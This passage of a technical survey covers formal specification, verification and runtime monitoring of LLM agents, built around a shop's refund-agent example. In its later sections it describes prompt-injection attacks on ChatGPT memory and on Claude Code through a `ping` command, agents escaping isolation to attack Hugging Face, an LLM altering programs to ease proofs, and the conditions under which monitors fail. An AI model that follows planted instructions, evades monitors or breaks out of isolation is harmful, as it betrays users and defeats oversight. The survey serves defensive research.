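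The assumption about p matters much more. If some transition appears in only one conversation in 10,000, the formula requires about 69,000 traces. We can't check this assumption from the records alone, because they may be missing rare transitions.

### An unverified refund that never happened

Even with every transition, the automaton may accept things the agent has never done. Suppose the shop's records contain many runs of just two kinds:

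- user, verify, lookup, refund
- user, lookup, answer

The merged automaton has these transitions:

| Last activity | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Start | user |
| user | verify, lookup |
| verify | lookup |
| lookup | refund, answer |

This automaton accepts "user, lookup, refund", which violates the shop's first rule because it has no identity check before the refund. No trace contained this sequence. Merging the two lookup points discarded the information about whether a check came earlier, so the automaton allows a refund after a lookup that directly follows the user's message. More runs of the same two kinds wouldn't correct this.

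The automaton also accepts "user, verify, lookup, answer", which is harmless but was not in the records either. Some generalization is necessary, because an automaton that accepted only recorded sequences would reject most new conversations. But the construction cannot distinguish the harmless new sequence from the dangerous one.

Cho and colleagues' own tests suggest that this could matter in practice. They deleted single steps from real τ²-bench traces, and the automata still accepted about 20% of the altered traces for retail, 23% for airlines and 39% for telecoms. They attribute this to short traces often remaining valid after a deletion. They don't report which steps they deleted, but an agent that skips an identity check also produces a trace with a missing step.

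If each state recorded the last two activities, the example would be fixed, because a lookup after a check would differ from a lookup after the user's message. But the problem would return if the agent always looked up the order twice. The shop's rule requires keeping track of one fact, that a check has succeeded, until the conversation ends.

### Using an LLM to group actions

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, Alergia, which merges two points in the tree only if what follows them is statistically similar. In the refund example, a lookup after a check always leads to a refund, and a lookup without one always leads to an answer. With enough runs, Alergia would keep the two lookups apart, and the resulting model would reject the unverified refund. This would take about 12 runs of each kind at the setting Cho and colleagues used when they compared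 their method with Alergia. With fewer, Alergia would merge the lookups because the difference could be due to chance.

Keeping more states apart leaves fewer observations for each one. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, Alergia needed up to six times as many states, so features from its automata usually predicted failure less well.

ATLAS also prepares the traces differently. It was built for agents that write free-form commands and may have no short list of tool names to use as activities. An LLM proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and then labels every step. These categories could hide important distinctions. For example, if the LLM put successful and failed identity checks in the same category, no rule learned from the labels could require a check to succeed.

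Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried ATLAS on an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. ATLAS turned each machine's runs into a Markov chain. In one chain, the agent discovered it could run any command as an administrator but used this to take over the machine immediately only 30% of the time. They also used the chains to suggest one step at a time to a much smaller LLM, which raised its success rate from 1 in 60 runs to 23 in 60.

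So the chains contain information about how to do the task, but that doesn't make them specifications of what an agent *should* do. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal verification of the chains to future work.

### Gold's theorem

The unverified refund is an example of a general difficulty that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. In his set-up, a learner sees acceptable sequences one at a time and, after each one, guesses the full set. Every acceptable sequence eventually appears, but the learner never sees an unacceptable one. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and stays that way.

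Gold showed that no learner can always succeed from good examples alone if the possible answers include every finite set of sequences and at least one infinite set. This rules out learning automata in general from such examples.

To see why, suppose a learner can identify every finite set. If it sees only conversations with one lookup, it must eventually guess that exactly one lookup is allowed, because that might be the right answer. It then also sees conversations with two lookups until it guesses "one or two", then conversations with three, and so on. If this continues forever, the learner sees every number of lookups, so the right answer is "any number", but it never settles on that answer because it keeps changing its guess.

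There are two ways around the theorem. One is to consider fewer possible answers. An automaton that depends only on adjacent pairs of activities is easy to learn, because the learner only has to collect the pairs, and the bound of 693 traces shows how quickly this can happen. But no automaton of this kind can express the shop's first rule, because any that accepts both kinds of run in the example must also accept the unverified refund. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they recover the observed pairs rather than the process that produced them, and that an attacker's trace can pass if it uses only those pairs.

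The other way is to show the learner bad examples as well as good ones. Gold showed that this makes a much larger class of languages learnable, including all those that finite automata can describe.

### Common behaviour and correct behaviour

Even if a learner recovered the agent's behaviour exactly, the result would describe only what the agent does, not what it should do. Ammons and colleagues could treat common behaviour as a guide to correct behaviour because they were studying working programs. Many agents are not that reliable. In Cho and colleagues' data, web agents completed their tasks in only 13.4% of runs, so a specification based on the most common behaviour would favour the failed runs.

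An agent that completes most of its tasks can still have a common bad habit. For example, the refund agent might skip the identity check whenever a customer sounds impatient. If that happened in a fifth of conversations, the automaton would include the skipped check.

Correct behaviour, on the other hand, can be rare. Perhaps once a year, the agent notices a forged receipt and passes the case to the fraud team. Step 4 of the construction would probably drop that transition, and a monitor that enforced the automaton would then block this correct action. The same step would drop a single leak of the customer list, so frequency alone doesn't distinguish correct behaviour from a violation.

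Learning only from successful runs helps if runs are labeled reliably. But τ-bench can count a run as successful even if the agent skipped a required confirmation, so a rule mined from successful runs could still permit skipping it.

### Learning from what people choose

The shop's clerks may be a better source, because they know things about the job that nobody wrote down. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what a person wants from what they do. It assumes that the person acts to get a high total reward, and looks for a reward function (a score for each situation or action) that would explain their choices.

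In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. There are usually many, and one is always a reward of zero for everything, because then every choice is equally good.

Suppose the records cover only refund requests, and the clerks always check the customer's identity first. One caller in 20 is an impostor. A clerk loses 100 points for paying an impostor and 1 point for each check, and checks always catch impostors. Skipping a check loses 5 points on average, so a clerk who wants to avoid paying impostors will check. But a clerk who wants to do as many checks as possible, perhaps because a manager counts them, will also check every time.

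| What the clerk cares about | Score for checking | Score for skipping | Check someone who only asks for the opening hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not paying impostors | −1 | −5 | No |
| Doing many checks | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three reward functions fit the records perfectly, and more refund requests wouldn't show which one is right. They make different predictions about a customer who only asks when the shop opens, so an agent that learned the wrong one might demand identification from everybody.

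Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed choice much better than the alternatives, while penalizing large rewards. This sensibly rules out the zero reward, but it is only a rule for choosing an answer and gives no evidence about what the clerks want.

### When people make mistakes

In the example, all the clerks chose the best action for their goals. Real clerks get tired and cut corners, which makes the specification harder to infer. Suppose they check everyone's identity except when the shop is busy. They may think a short queue is worth some fraud, or they may want to prevent fraud but forget to check under pressure. The records are the same in both cases, but the specification should allow unverified refunds at busy times if the clerks are skipping the check deliberately and forbid them if the clerks are forgetting.

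Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), proved a general version of this. They describe behaviour as the output of a planner p applied to a reward R, where the planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who perfectly maximizes R behaves just like someone who perfectly minimizes −R. Even if we knew what the clerks would do in every situation, we couldn't tell from that alone whether they want to prevent fraud or want to cause it and reliably fail.

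Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. For any pattern of behaviour, we can define a reward that gives one point for following it and nothing for anything else. A perfect maximizer of that reward will reproduce the behaviour, mistakes included. Describing this pair of reward and maximizer takes barely more information than describing the behaviour itself, and no pair that produces the behaviour can be much simpler than that. So an absurd explanation, in which every mistake was deliberate, is about as simple as any explanation can be. The true explanation may well be more complicated, because it has to separate the clerk's goals from their biases.

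People still infer what others want all the time, using assumptions about human beings that aren't in the records. With those assumptions, we would say at once that the clerks probably forgot. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an algorithm needs assumptions of this kind too.

### Constraints, instructions and preferences

Knowing the clerks' main goal makes it easier to infer the rules that limit how they pursue it. Scobee and Sastry (2020) take the goal as given and look for the constraints that make the recorded behaviour most likely. Suppose the clerks want to finish conversations quickly, and a model of this goal predicts that they would skip the identity check 60% of the time if no rule required it. The probability of seeing ten refunds in a row with a check would then be 0.4^10, or about one in 9,500. If a rule forbids skipping the check, the probability is 1, so the records are about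 9,500 times more likely with the rule than without it.

This method can learn from events that don't happen, because it estimates how often they would happen if no rule forbade them. A rule that forbids nothing gains no support, since it doesn't change the probabilities. But a rule that forbids everything outside the records would score higher than one that forbids less, so the analyst has to limit which rules are candidates. The method can also mistake an obstacle for a rule. If the clerks always check identity because their software won't open the refund form until they do, their behavior is little evidence of whether they think a check is necessary.

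Written instructions are another form of evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) considers a designer who gives a robot a reward function that works where the robot was trained. In the paper's example, the designer thinks about grass and dirt paths but forgets lava, which didn't appear in training. A robot that took the reward literally might walk through the lava. Under the paper's method, the robot instead infers which true goals could have led the designer to write that reward for the training environment. Since the designer's reward gives no information about lava, the robot is uncertain about it and goes around.

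A shop might write its refund instructions when it sells only kettles and later start selling gift cards, which thieves can spend immediately. An agent using this approach would treat the instructions as weak evidence of what the shop wants done with gift cards, and would ask before refunding one. The approach needs a reasonable list of possible goals to start from.

Some preferences are easier to express by comparing examples. The shop's managers could choose the better draft from each pair of emails. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Findeis and colleagues, describes how to turn such choices into a short list of principles. An LLM proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals and uses an LLM to test how well each principle predicts the choices.

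This could help with politeness, which the earlier formulas left out. But if the polite emails also tended to be longer, "prefer the longer email" might predict the managers' choices equally well. The principles are also written in English, so translating them into rules a program can enforce raises all the same problems as translating a policy manual.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a simple game how bad examples can correct a mistaken rule. A player must cross a frozen lake without falling into one of three holes. From two successful and two failed attempts, the paper's program learned that the player must reach the goal and must never move up. This rule fitted all four attempts but was wrong. A player that followed it went straight down and fell into a hole.

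They added this failure to the examples, and the program learned to avoid two of the holes. The next player fell into the third, and after that failure the program learned to avoid all three. The final rule compared the player's position with the positions of the holes, so it also worked on boards with different layouts.

Each correction in the game required a player to fall into a hole. The equivalent for a shop would be a wrong refund, so it is better to find failures in a test environment. Red-teaming helps because each successful attack is a bad example that somebody has already labelled. In the refund example, a single trace of an unverified refund, labelled as a violation, would rule out the merged automaton.

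A correction gives more detail than a label on a whole conversation. If a supervisor stops the agent just before it makes a refund and runs an identity check instead, the result is a bad trace and a good trace that are identical up to that step, which pinpoints the mistake. With only a label on the finished conversation, the learning algorithm might attribute the problem to the amount or the wording of the email.

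Questions about traces that nobody has observed, like the one that separated Once from Each, help here too. The merged automaton and one that remembers whether a check has succeeded classify "user, lookup, refund" differently, so the manager's verdict on that trace can decide between them when thousands of ordinary runs could not. If each question rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough to choose among about a thousand. The same approach would separate the two clerks' goals in the table, by asking whether clerks should check the identity of someone who wants to know the opening hours.

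Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an unknown automaton exactly from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular sequence is acceptable, and whether the current guess at the automaton is right. If the guess is wrong, the answer must include a counterexample, a sequence that the guess classifies incorrectly. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton and the length of the counterexamples.

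A manager can answer the first kind of question, but usually can't tell whether an automaton is right by looking at it. The shop could test the guess on many sequences instead, but this would give only statistical evidence that the guess is correct. The shop also needs the manager's answers to be consistent and the activities to include everything that matters. If every refund appears only as "refund", no question about sequences of activities will reveal that the shop wants a limit on the amount.

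## Proving properties before the agent runs

Once the shop has settled on a rule, a verifier can try to prove that the agent will never break it. As in the earlier two-state proof, the verifier assumes the LLM can request any tool call at any time, so the surrounding program must prevent every violation. Tiffany and colleagues made a similar assumption when they let an attacker control the agent in their tests of Sapien. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the LLM to a program running on an operating system. The operating system has to handle every request safely, including hostile ones, without predicting what the program will ask for.

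### A proof for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's harness has only one restriction so far. It blocks refunds until the agent has looked up an order, because it needs the order's details to make the payment. The harness therefore has two states, "no order" and "order loaded". The LLM may request any tool in either state, and an identity check may succeed or fail.

The rule "no refund before verification" becomes a second machine, the monitor described earlier, with the states "unverified", "verified" and "violated".

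A model checker runs the two machines together. Their combined state is a pair (s, q), where s is the harness's state and q is the rule's. If an event e takes the harness from s to s′, the pair moves to (s′, δ(q, e)), where δ(q, e) is the state the rule's machine enters from q when e happens. The rule holds if no sequence of events leads from the starting pair to a pair in which q is "violated".

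The model checker follows every possible event from the starting pair and records each new pair it reaches:

| Harness | Rule | Shortest way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| No order | Unverified | Start |
| Order loaded | Unverified | `lookup_order` |
| No order | Verified | `verify_identity` (success) |
| Order loaded | Verified | `lookup_order`, `verify_identity` (success) |
| Order loaded | Violated | `lookup_order`, `refund` |

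The last row is a counterexample, in which the agent looks up an order and refunds it without checking who is asking.

To fix this, a developer adds the gate from the two-state proof, a bit that blocks refunds while it is 0 and changes to 1 when an identity check succeeds. The harness now has four states, so there are 12 possible pairs, but the search reaches only four. In those four, either the bit is 0 and the rule is in "unverified", or the bit is 1 and the rule is in "verified", each with or without an order loaded. No event leads out of these pairs, so the violation is unreachable, however long the conversation.

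The verifier can also prove this without listing the pairs. It uses the claim that the bit is 1 exactly when the rule is in "verified", and that the rule is never in "violated". This claim is an inductive invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every event keeps it true. A successful check changes the bit and the rule's state together. A refund happens only when the bit is 1, so the rule is then in "verified" and the refund can't violate it. The other events change neither. A solver can check such an invariant one event at a time.

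Model checking can also find mistakes in the gate. If the developer lets any call to `verify_identity` set the bit, even a failed one, the search returns the sequence `lookup_order`, `verify_identity` (failure), `refund`. A tester who only played honest customers would never find this error, because their identity checks would all succeed.

All of this applies to a simplified model of the harness, not to its code. Sun and colleagues check code directly, but their model checker follows loops only up to a chosen number of passes. Applying this method with a limit of 50 passes to a harness that handles one tool call per pass would cover conversations of up to 50 calls. The invariant covers conversations of any length, but someone has to show that it describes the code.

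### Reading the model from a workflow graph

Some agents already come with a model, because developers often build them in frameworks that represent an agent as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each permitted move to another step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph automatically from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. The program labels each node by type, for example as an LLM call, a tool, a router that picks a branch, or a human approval. It then checks for structural defects such as dead ends and loops that never reach an exit.

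In Agentproof's main example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal ones. A developer adds a drafting step for normal emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so replies to normal emails never go out. Agentproof reports the dead end and the path that leads to it. One test with a normal email would also reveal this, but in a larger graph, testers may rarely reach the faulty branch.

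For rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with an automaton, as in the refund example. For human approval, it uses a simpler method. It deletes every human node and checks whether a sensitive tool is still reachable, which would mean that some path avoids approval. The shop could check its own rule the same way, by deleting `verify_identity` and looking for a path to `refund`.

Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they wrote, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five (28%) had structural defects, and ten (56%) failed a rule requiring human approval. Xavier and colleagues included known mistakes on purpose, so these figures don't show how common such defects are. The approval rule was crude, since it only required a human node somewhere in the graph. Excluding the cases they considered arguable, they report one false alarm and a precision of 75% for this check, which implies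 that three of the ten were clear violations and six were arguable.

The checks are fast, with the structural ones taking about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. In one workflow, exhaustive search also found a path on which an email draft got no human review. None of ten random runs took that path.

The guarantee depends on how well the graph describes the agent. Agentproof gives a tool node the same event whether the tool succeeds or fails, so it couldn't distinguish the shop's correct gate from the faulty one. In LangGraph, it identifies human approval by checking for "human" in the node's name, so it would miss `manager_approval` and presumably count `humanize_reply` as approval. It also treats every branch as possible, even one whose condition can never be true, which can cause false alarms. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

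Some of the sample rules are questionable too. The one for software deployment, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after deployment, when most companies would want it before. The automaton that Xavier and colleagues define for this kind of rule reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before any approval, so an agent that deployed once and never got approval would pass.

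The graph also gives the method little information when the LLM chooses freely among its tools, as it does in the refund agent. It has one LLM node with edges to every tool and back, so it allows the tools in any order. Agentproof would correctly report that a refund can precede verification. But if the developer put a verification gate in the refund tool's code, the graph wouldn't show it, and Agentproof would still report the same problem.

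### Proving a policy that an LLM wrote

If the gate is code, a verifier can prove things about that code, even if an LLM wrote it. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have an LLM turn a security request into a Python function that allows or denies an action. The LLM also writes the conditions the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities in the request, or picks plausible answers itself if no user is available. It then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a verifier for Python, which tries to prove

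{C_pre} p {C_post}

Here p is the function, and C_pre and C_post are its preconditions and postconditions. For example, a postcondition might require p to return "deny" whenever the refund exceeds the order's value. If the proof fails, the LLM revises the code and tries again.

The proof doesn't show that the conditions match what the user wanted, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check this.

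A second gap appears when the agent runs, because another LLM extracts the function's arguments, such as an email's recipient, from the agent's text. In an example from Miculicich and colleagues' prompt, the request is to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson". The extracted recipients include dona@example.com, which is not in the request. A rule against emailing outsiders would then be applied to a guessed address, and the proof does not establish that the guess is right. The shop could avoid this by taking the order number and amount directly from the proposed tool call.

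On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. The agent completed 63.3% of its tasks, compared with 42.1% when it was under attack without a defence. An ordinary LLM guardrail, which got the same information and judged whether each action broke the policy, also reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark can't show how much the proof contributes. Testing with an adaptive attacker might reveal a difference between a proven function and an LLM's judgement, but the attacker would probably target the LLM that fills in the function's arguments first.

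### Proving a whole agent program

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, have an LLM write the agent's whole program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier must prove that the program meets the user's specification on every valid input. The program still calls LLMs while it runs, so SEVerA puts each call in a wrapper with its own contract:

1. The wrapper asks the LLM for an output and checks it against the contract.
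2. If the output passes, the wrapper returns it.
3. If not, the wrapper tells the LLM which conditions failed and asks again, up to five attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback program that Dafny has already proved to meet the contract.

In the shop, the contract might forbid any refund that breaks a rule, and the fallback might pass the customer to a clerk. Whatever the LLM produces, the wrapper's output meets the contract. Banerjee and colleagues prove a result of the form

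φ ⟹ for all θ and x, Φ(x) ⟹ Ψ(x, f_θ(x))

Here θ stands for the LLM's weights, x for the input and f_θ(x) for the program's output. Φ is the precondition, Ψ is the postcondition, and φ contains the facts that SEVerA assumes about the functions the program uses. Because the result holds for all θ, a developer can fine-tune the LLM without repeating the proof.

Fine-tuning improves performance on a reward, such as the share of tasks completed, but no proof covers that performance. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to write mathematical expressions that answered word problems. The contract required the expressions to be well-formed, and the model was rewarded when they were correct. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 53% to 66%. Every expression was well-formed before and after fine-tuning, so the answers that were still wrong, about a third, did not violate the contract.

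Banerjee and colleagues also tested SEVerA on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The contract for these tasks uses Kamath and colleagues' checker, which decides whether a proposed tool call is allowed given the calls so far. If every call passes, the whole trace satisfies the formulas, but the check doesn't cover anything the formulas leave out.

| Method, all with Qwen3-8B | Retail tasks completed | Retail conversations with a violation | Airline tasks completed | Airline conversations with a violation |
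|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Kamath and colleagues' system | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

The SEVerA paper argues that constraints improve performance as well as safety, because they rule out bad programs and steer the LLM towards better ones. The customer-service results are weak evidence for this, because chance could easily explain the differences. The paper's dataset sizes and percentages imply that the tests covered 97 retail and 38 airline tasks, so SEVerA completed only four more retail tasks and three more airline tasks with the constraints than without.

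A larger experiment on about 700 programs supports them better. The LLM had to add annotations that let Dafny verify each program, but sometimes it changed the program itself to make the proof easier. SEVerA succeeded on 89% of the programs with a contract forbidding such changes, and on 79% without it.

Safety often came from the fallback, which produced the final output in 16% of retail cases and 22% of airline cases but completed only about 5% of tasks by itself. Fine-tuning might reduce the need for the fallback, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't fine-tune on τ²-bench because the conversations were too long. SEVerA can also fail to find a verified program, as it did for two of the 35 problems in another experiment on fitting formulas to data.

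The proof also depends on code that SEVerA doesn't verify: the functions the user supplies, including the policy checker, and the tool that translates the finished Dafny program into Python.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The shop's rules restrict what the agent does, whatever its reasons. To prevent prompt injection, a verifier might instead want to prove that a stranger's text has no influence on the agent's actions. Let r be the user's request and let u and u′ be any two untrusted texts. The requirement is

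actions(r, u) = actions(r, u′)

Checking that an email's content doesn't change an agent's actions requires comparing two runs in which the email says different things. A monitor that has only one trace can't check this directly, because the trace doesn't show what the agent would have done if the email had said something else.

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, recording, for example, whether it is secret or came from an untrusted source. Anything computed from several pieces of data gets the strictest of their labels. The harness can then block payments whose recipient was determined by untrusted data, or prevent secret data from being sent to an outside website.

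*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure of information flow in every one. In one, a web page or document contained hidden instructions that ChatGPT's Mac app saved in its long-term memory. From then on, the app leaked the user's conversations by putting their text in the web address of an invisible image that it loaded from the attacker's server. Labels could have prevented this, but only if they stayed attached to the saved memory between conversations.

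Labels are hard to use with LLMs because anything an LLM reads can influence whatever it writes afterward. Once the LLM has read one untrusted email, the harness has to label all its later output as untrusted. An agent that reads email would soon be unable to do anything important.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, deals with this by using two LLMs. The first sees only the user's request and writes a program. The second reads untrusted data but can't call tools. For "refund the person who paid me last week", a simplified program might be:

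```
payments = list_transactions()
payer = read(payments, "Who paid me last week?")
amount = read(payments, "How much did they pay?")
send_money(payer, amount)
```

The function `read` calls the second LLM. An instruction hidden in a transaction can't add a step to the program, because the first LLM finished writing it before the second LLM read the transactions. But the instruction can still make the second LLM return "Eve" as the payer. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from, and a policy can require the user's confirmation before money goes to a recipient taken from untrusted text. Untrusted data can also affect which steps run if the program branches on it.

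FIDES, a 2025 design from Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop but hides untrusted tool results from the main LLM. The harness stores each result in a variable, which the LLM can pass to another tool without reading it. If the LLM reads it, the conversation becomes untrusted and the harness refuses risky calls from then on. A separate LLM can answer a narrow question about a hidden result, such as whether an email mentions a refund. If the answer is limited to yes or no, the email's author can influence only one bit.

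These restrictions make agents less useful. When CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Requests like the TODO list are especially hard for this kind of design, as they were for Sapien's policy generator.

### Too many states

The refund example had 12 combined states, but realistic models can be far larger. To enforce one refund per order, the harness has to track which orders it has refunded. With n orders there are 2^n combinations, which is about a million for 20 orders and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Researchers call this exponential growth "state explosion."

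The shop can avoid it here because refunding one order doesn't affect whether another is eligible. The shop only has to prove the rule for a single arbitrary order, which is either refunded or not. For amounts, a solver can check an inductive invariant such as "the total refunded on this order never exceeds its value" without trying every possible amount.

Another approach is to divide the program into parts. Sun and colleagues check each function separately and replace many of the functions it calls with their contracts. This makes large programs manageable because no single query has to contain the whole program, but the results depend on the contracts. For example, the proof for a function that issues refunds might assume that its caller has checked the customer's identity, and someone has to prove that every caller does.

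Xavier and colleagues avoided state explosion by leaving data out of their graphs. The largest combined search on their 18 workflows had 24 states. But without amounts or order numbers, the graphs can't express two of the shop's rules.

### Plans made during the run

A fixed workflow exists before the agent starts, but a general assistant makes its plan after reading the request and often changes it later. Dantas and colleagues found that 15 of the 38 studies they reviewed verified something before execution, and most of these needed a finite workflow specified in advance. The verified plans were short, with 5 to 30 actions.

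This limit applies to proofs about a particular plan. The proof for the refund harness covers every plan, however long, because it relies only on what the harness does after each call. If an agent changes its workflow graph while running, Agentproof has to check the new graph, but this takes a tenth of a second or less.

Checking a plan written in English is harder, because a model checker needs a state machine. An LLM can translate the plan into one, but then the proof is about the translation. Suppose the agent plans to "confirm the details and then make the refund". The LLM might translate "confirm the details" as a successful identity check, and the model checker would then correctly report that the translated plan satisfies the shop's rule. When the agent carries out the original plan, it might confirm only the order number and refund someone whose identity it hadn't verified.

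SEVerA and CaMeL reduce this problem by running the program they checked, or a direct translation of it, so the agent can't reinterpret the plan. A proof about the harness avoids the problem because it makes no assumptions about the plan.

### Tools that accept anything

A tool such as `refund` is easy to model because it does only one thing, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands can do anything the computer allows. If the shop gave its agent such a tool on a machine that stored the payment system's password, the agent could make refunds without calling `refund`. A correct model includes this possibility, so the model checker will find a violation. If the model omits it, the proof will succeed but won't apply to the real agent.

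Listing safe commands is difficult. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, a programming agent that asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to outsiders. It didn't ask before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it gave to `ping`. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

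It is usually safer to remove the password and the network connection from the machine, or to replace the general tool with several narrow ones. Then the model can be simple and still accurate, although the agent can do less.

Tools that send text have a similar problem, because a proof can restrict who gets an email but not whether the email is truthful.

### More than one agent

Proving that two agents each follow a rule on their own doesn't prove that they follow it together. Suppose a shop has two refund agents and allows one refund per order. Before paying, each agent checks that nobody has already refunded the order. Either agent alone would follow the rule, but if both check the same order before either pays, the customer will get two refunds. The payment system has to check the order and reserve it in a single step, so that the second agent finds it already reserved.

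A model checker can find such errors by trying the agents' steps in every order, but the number of orders grows quickly. Two agents that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways. Verification is easier when the agents share little, because the verifier can then check each agent separately against a contract for what it shares with the others.

The model must also include every way agents can affect each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal evaluations at OpenAI. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got around their isolation through shared infrastructure. A proof that treated each agent as isolated would not have covered this attack.

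## Enforcing a specification while the agent runs

The proofs about the refund agent assume that a part of the harness, called the runtime monitor, refuses a bad call before it runs. A developer can write the monitor by hand, like the bit that blocks early refunds, or a program can build it from the formula.

### Building a monitor from a formula

One way to build a monitor is to keep track of what the formula still requires of the rest of the conversation. The shop's first rule is (¬refund) W verify, and we can split any weak until into a part about now and a part about later:

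p W q = q ∨ (p ∧ ¬◦¬(p W q))

Either q is true now, or p is true now and the same formula holds from the next position on, if there is one. For the shop's rule, this gives three cases:

- After a successful identity check, the formula becomes "true", so the rule requires nothing more.
- After a refund without a check, it becomes "false", so nothing can repair the violation.
- After any other event, it stays the same.

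These are the three states of the monitor described earlier. The one-refund-per-order rule works similarly. After the agent refunds order 1182, what remains of the rule includes "no more refunds on 1182". The table shows a monitor applying both rules.

| Proposed call | What the identity rule still requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order(1182)` | No refund until a check succeeds | Allowed |
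| `refund(1182, 40)` | No refund until a check succeeds | Refused, because the formula would become false |
| `verify_identity` | No refund until a check succeeds | Allowed, but the check fails |
| `verify_identity` | No refund until a check succeeds | Allowed, and the check succeeds |
| `refund(1182, 40)` | Nothing | Allowed |
| `refund(1182, 40)` | Nothing | Refused by the rule of one refund per order |

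The monitor has to allow or block a refund before the refund runs, but it can update its record of an identity check only after the tool returns a result.

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses this method. Its rules are contracts, which separate what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorized limit, assuming that the policy service supplies a valid limit. This separation lets the monitor report whether the agent or the service was at fault when something goes wrong.

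The time ContrAgent takes to check a call doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. Every permanent violation it reports is real, but it may report one late, because the remaining formula must first simplify to "false". Suppose a contract requires an email after every refund and also forbids emails to customers who have opted out. After a refund to one of those customers, the formula requires an email eventually and no email ever. The agent can't satisfy both, but unless ContrAgent simplifies this contradiction to "false", it treats the formula as an ordinary requirement that the agent hasn't met yet.

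### Refused calls and completed actions

In the table, the monitor refuses an early refund but allows a later one. This works only if the monitor doesn't count the refused refund as a refund. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that if a monitor treats an attempt as an event, the formula becomes false and stays false. The monitor would then refuse every later call, even after the customer had passed the identity check.

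Restarting the monitor after each refusal would erase its record of which customers had passed a check and which orders the agent had refunded. The monitor should instead evaluate each call against the actions that took effect, and keep refused attempts in a separate log for auditors.

Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every violation of a safety property under four conditions:

1. Every action goes through the monitor.
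2. The monitor handles one action at a time and knows exactly which actions have already taken effect.
3. It rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection stops the action, and so does a failure of the monitor.

The proof is by induction. At the start, nothing has happened, so there is no violation. A refused action changes nothing, and any action that goes ahead has passed the check.

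The conditions are harder to meet than they look. The first fails if one of the agent's tools bypasses the wrapper that reports its calls. The second fails if the harness runs two refunds in parallel and checks both before recording either. The fourth fails if the harness lets calls through when the monitor times out. Some frameworks also report an action only after it has started, so a monitor that relies on those reports can flag the action but can't prevent it.

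### What a monitor can make happen

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. It can enforce a safety property by stopping the run just before the action that would violate it. But suppose the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund, which is a liveness property. After the refund, the agent might still send the email, so the requirement hasn't been violated yet, and stopping the run would prevent the agent from sending it.

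Refusing individual calls is less disruptive than stopping the whole run, but a monitor still can't make the LLM act. Even if the monitor refuses every call except the one that sends the email, the LLM may never send it.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors that can also suppress and insert actions can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. Such a monitor could send a standard confirmation email after each refund, or hold the refund until the agent has written the email and then release both. Holding actions back is awkward with an LLM agent, which usually needs the refund's result before it can write a truthful email. Inserting actions works only if an ordinary program can produce the right action. A program can fill in a template, but it generally can't explain to a customer why her kettle leaks.

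ContrAgent relies partly on the LLM to comply with its contracts. If a contract requires a particular tool call immediately after some event, the monitor prompts the agent to make that call and rejects any other. If the contract only requires the call eventually, the monitor reminds the agent at the end of the conversation and records a failure if the agent still doesn't make the call. The monitor can also redirect a forbidden call to a safe alternative or pass the case to a person.

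### Choosing a logic for the monitor

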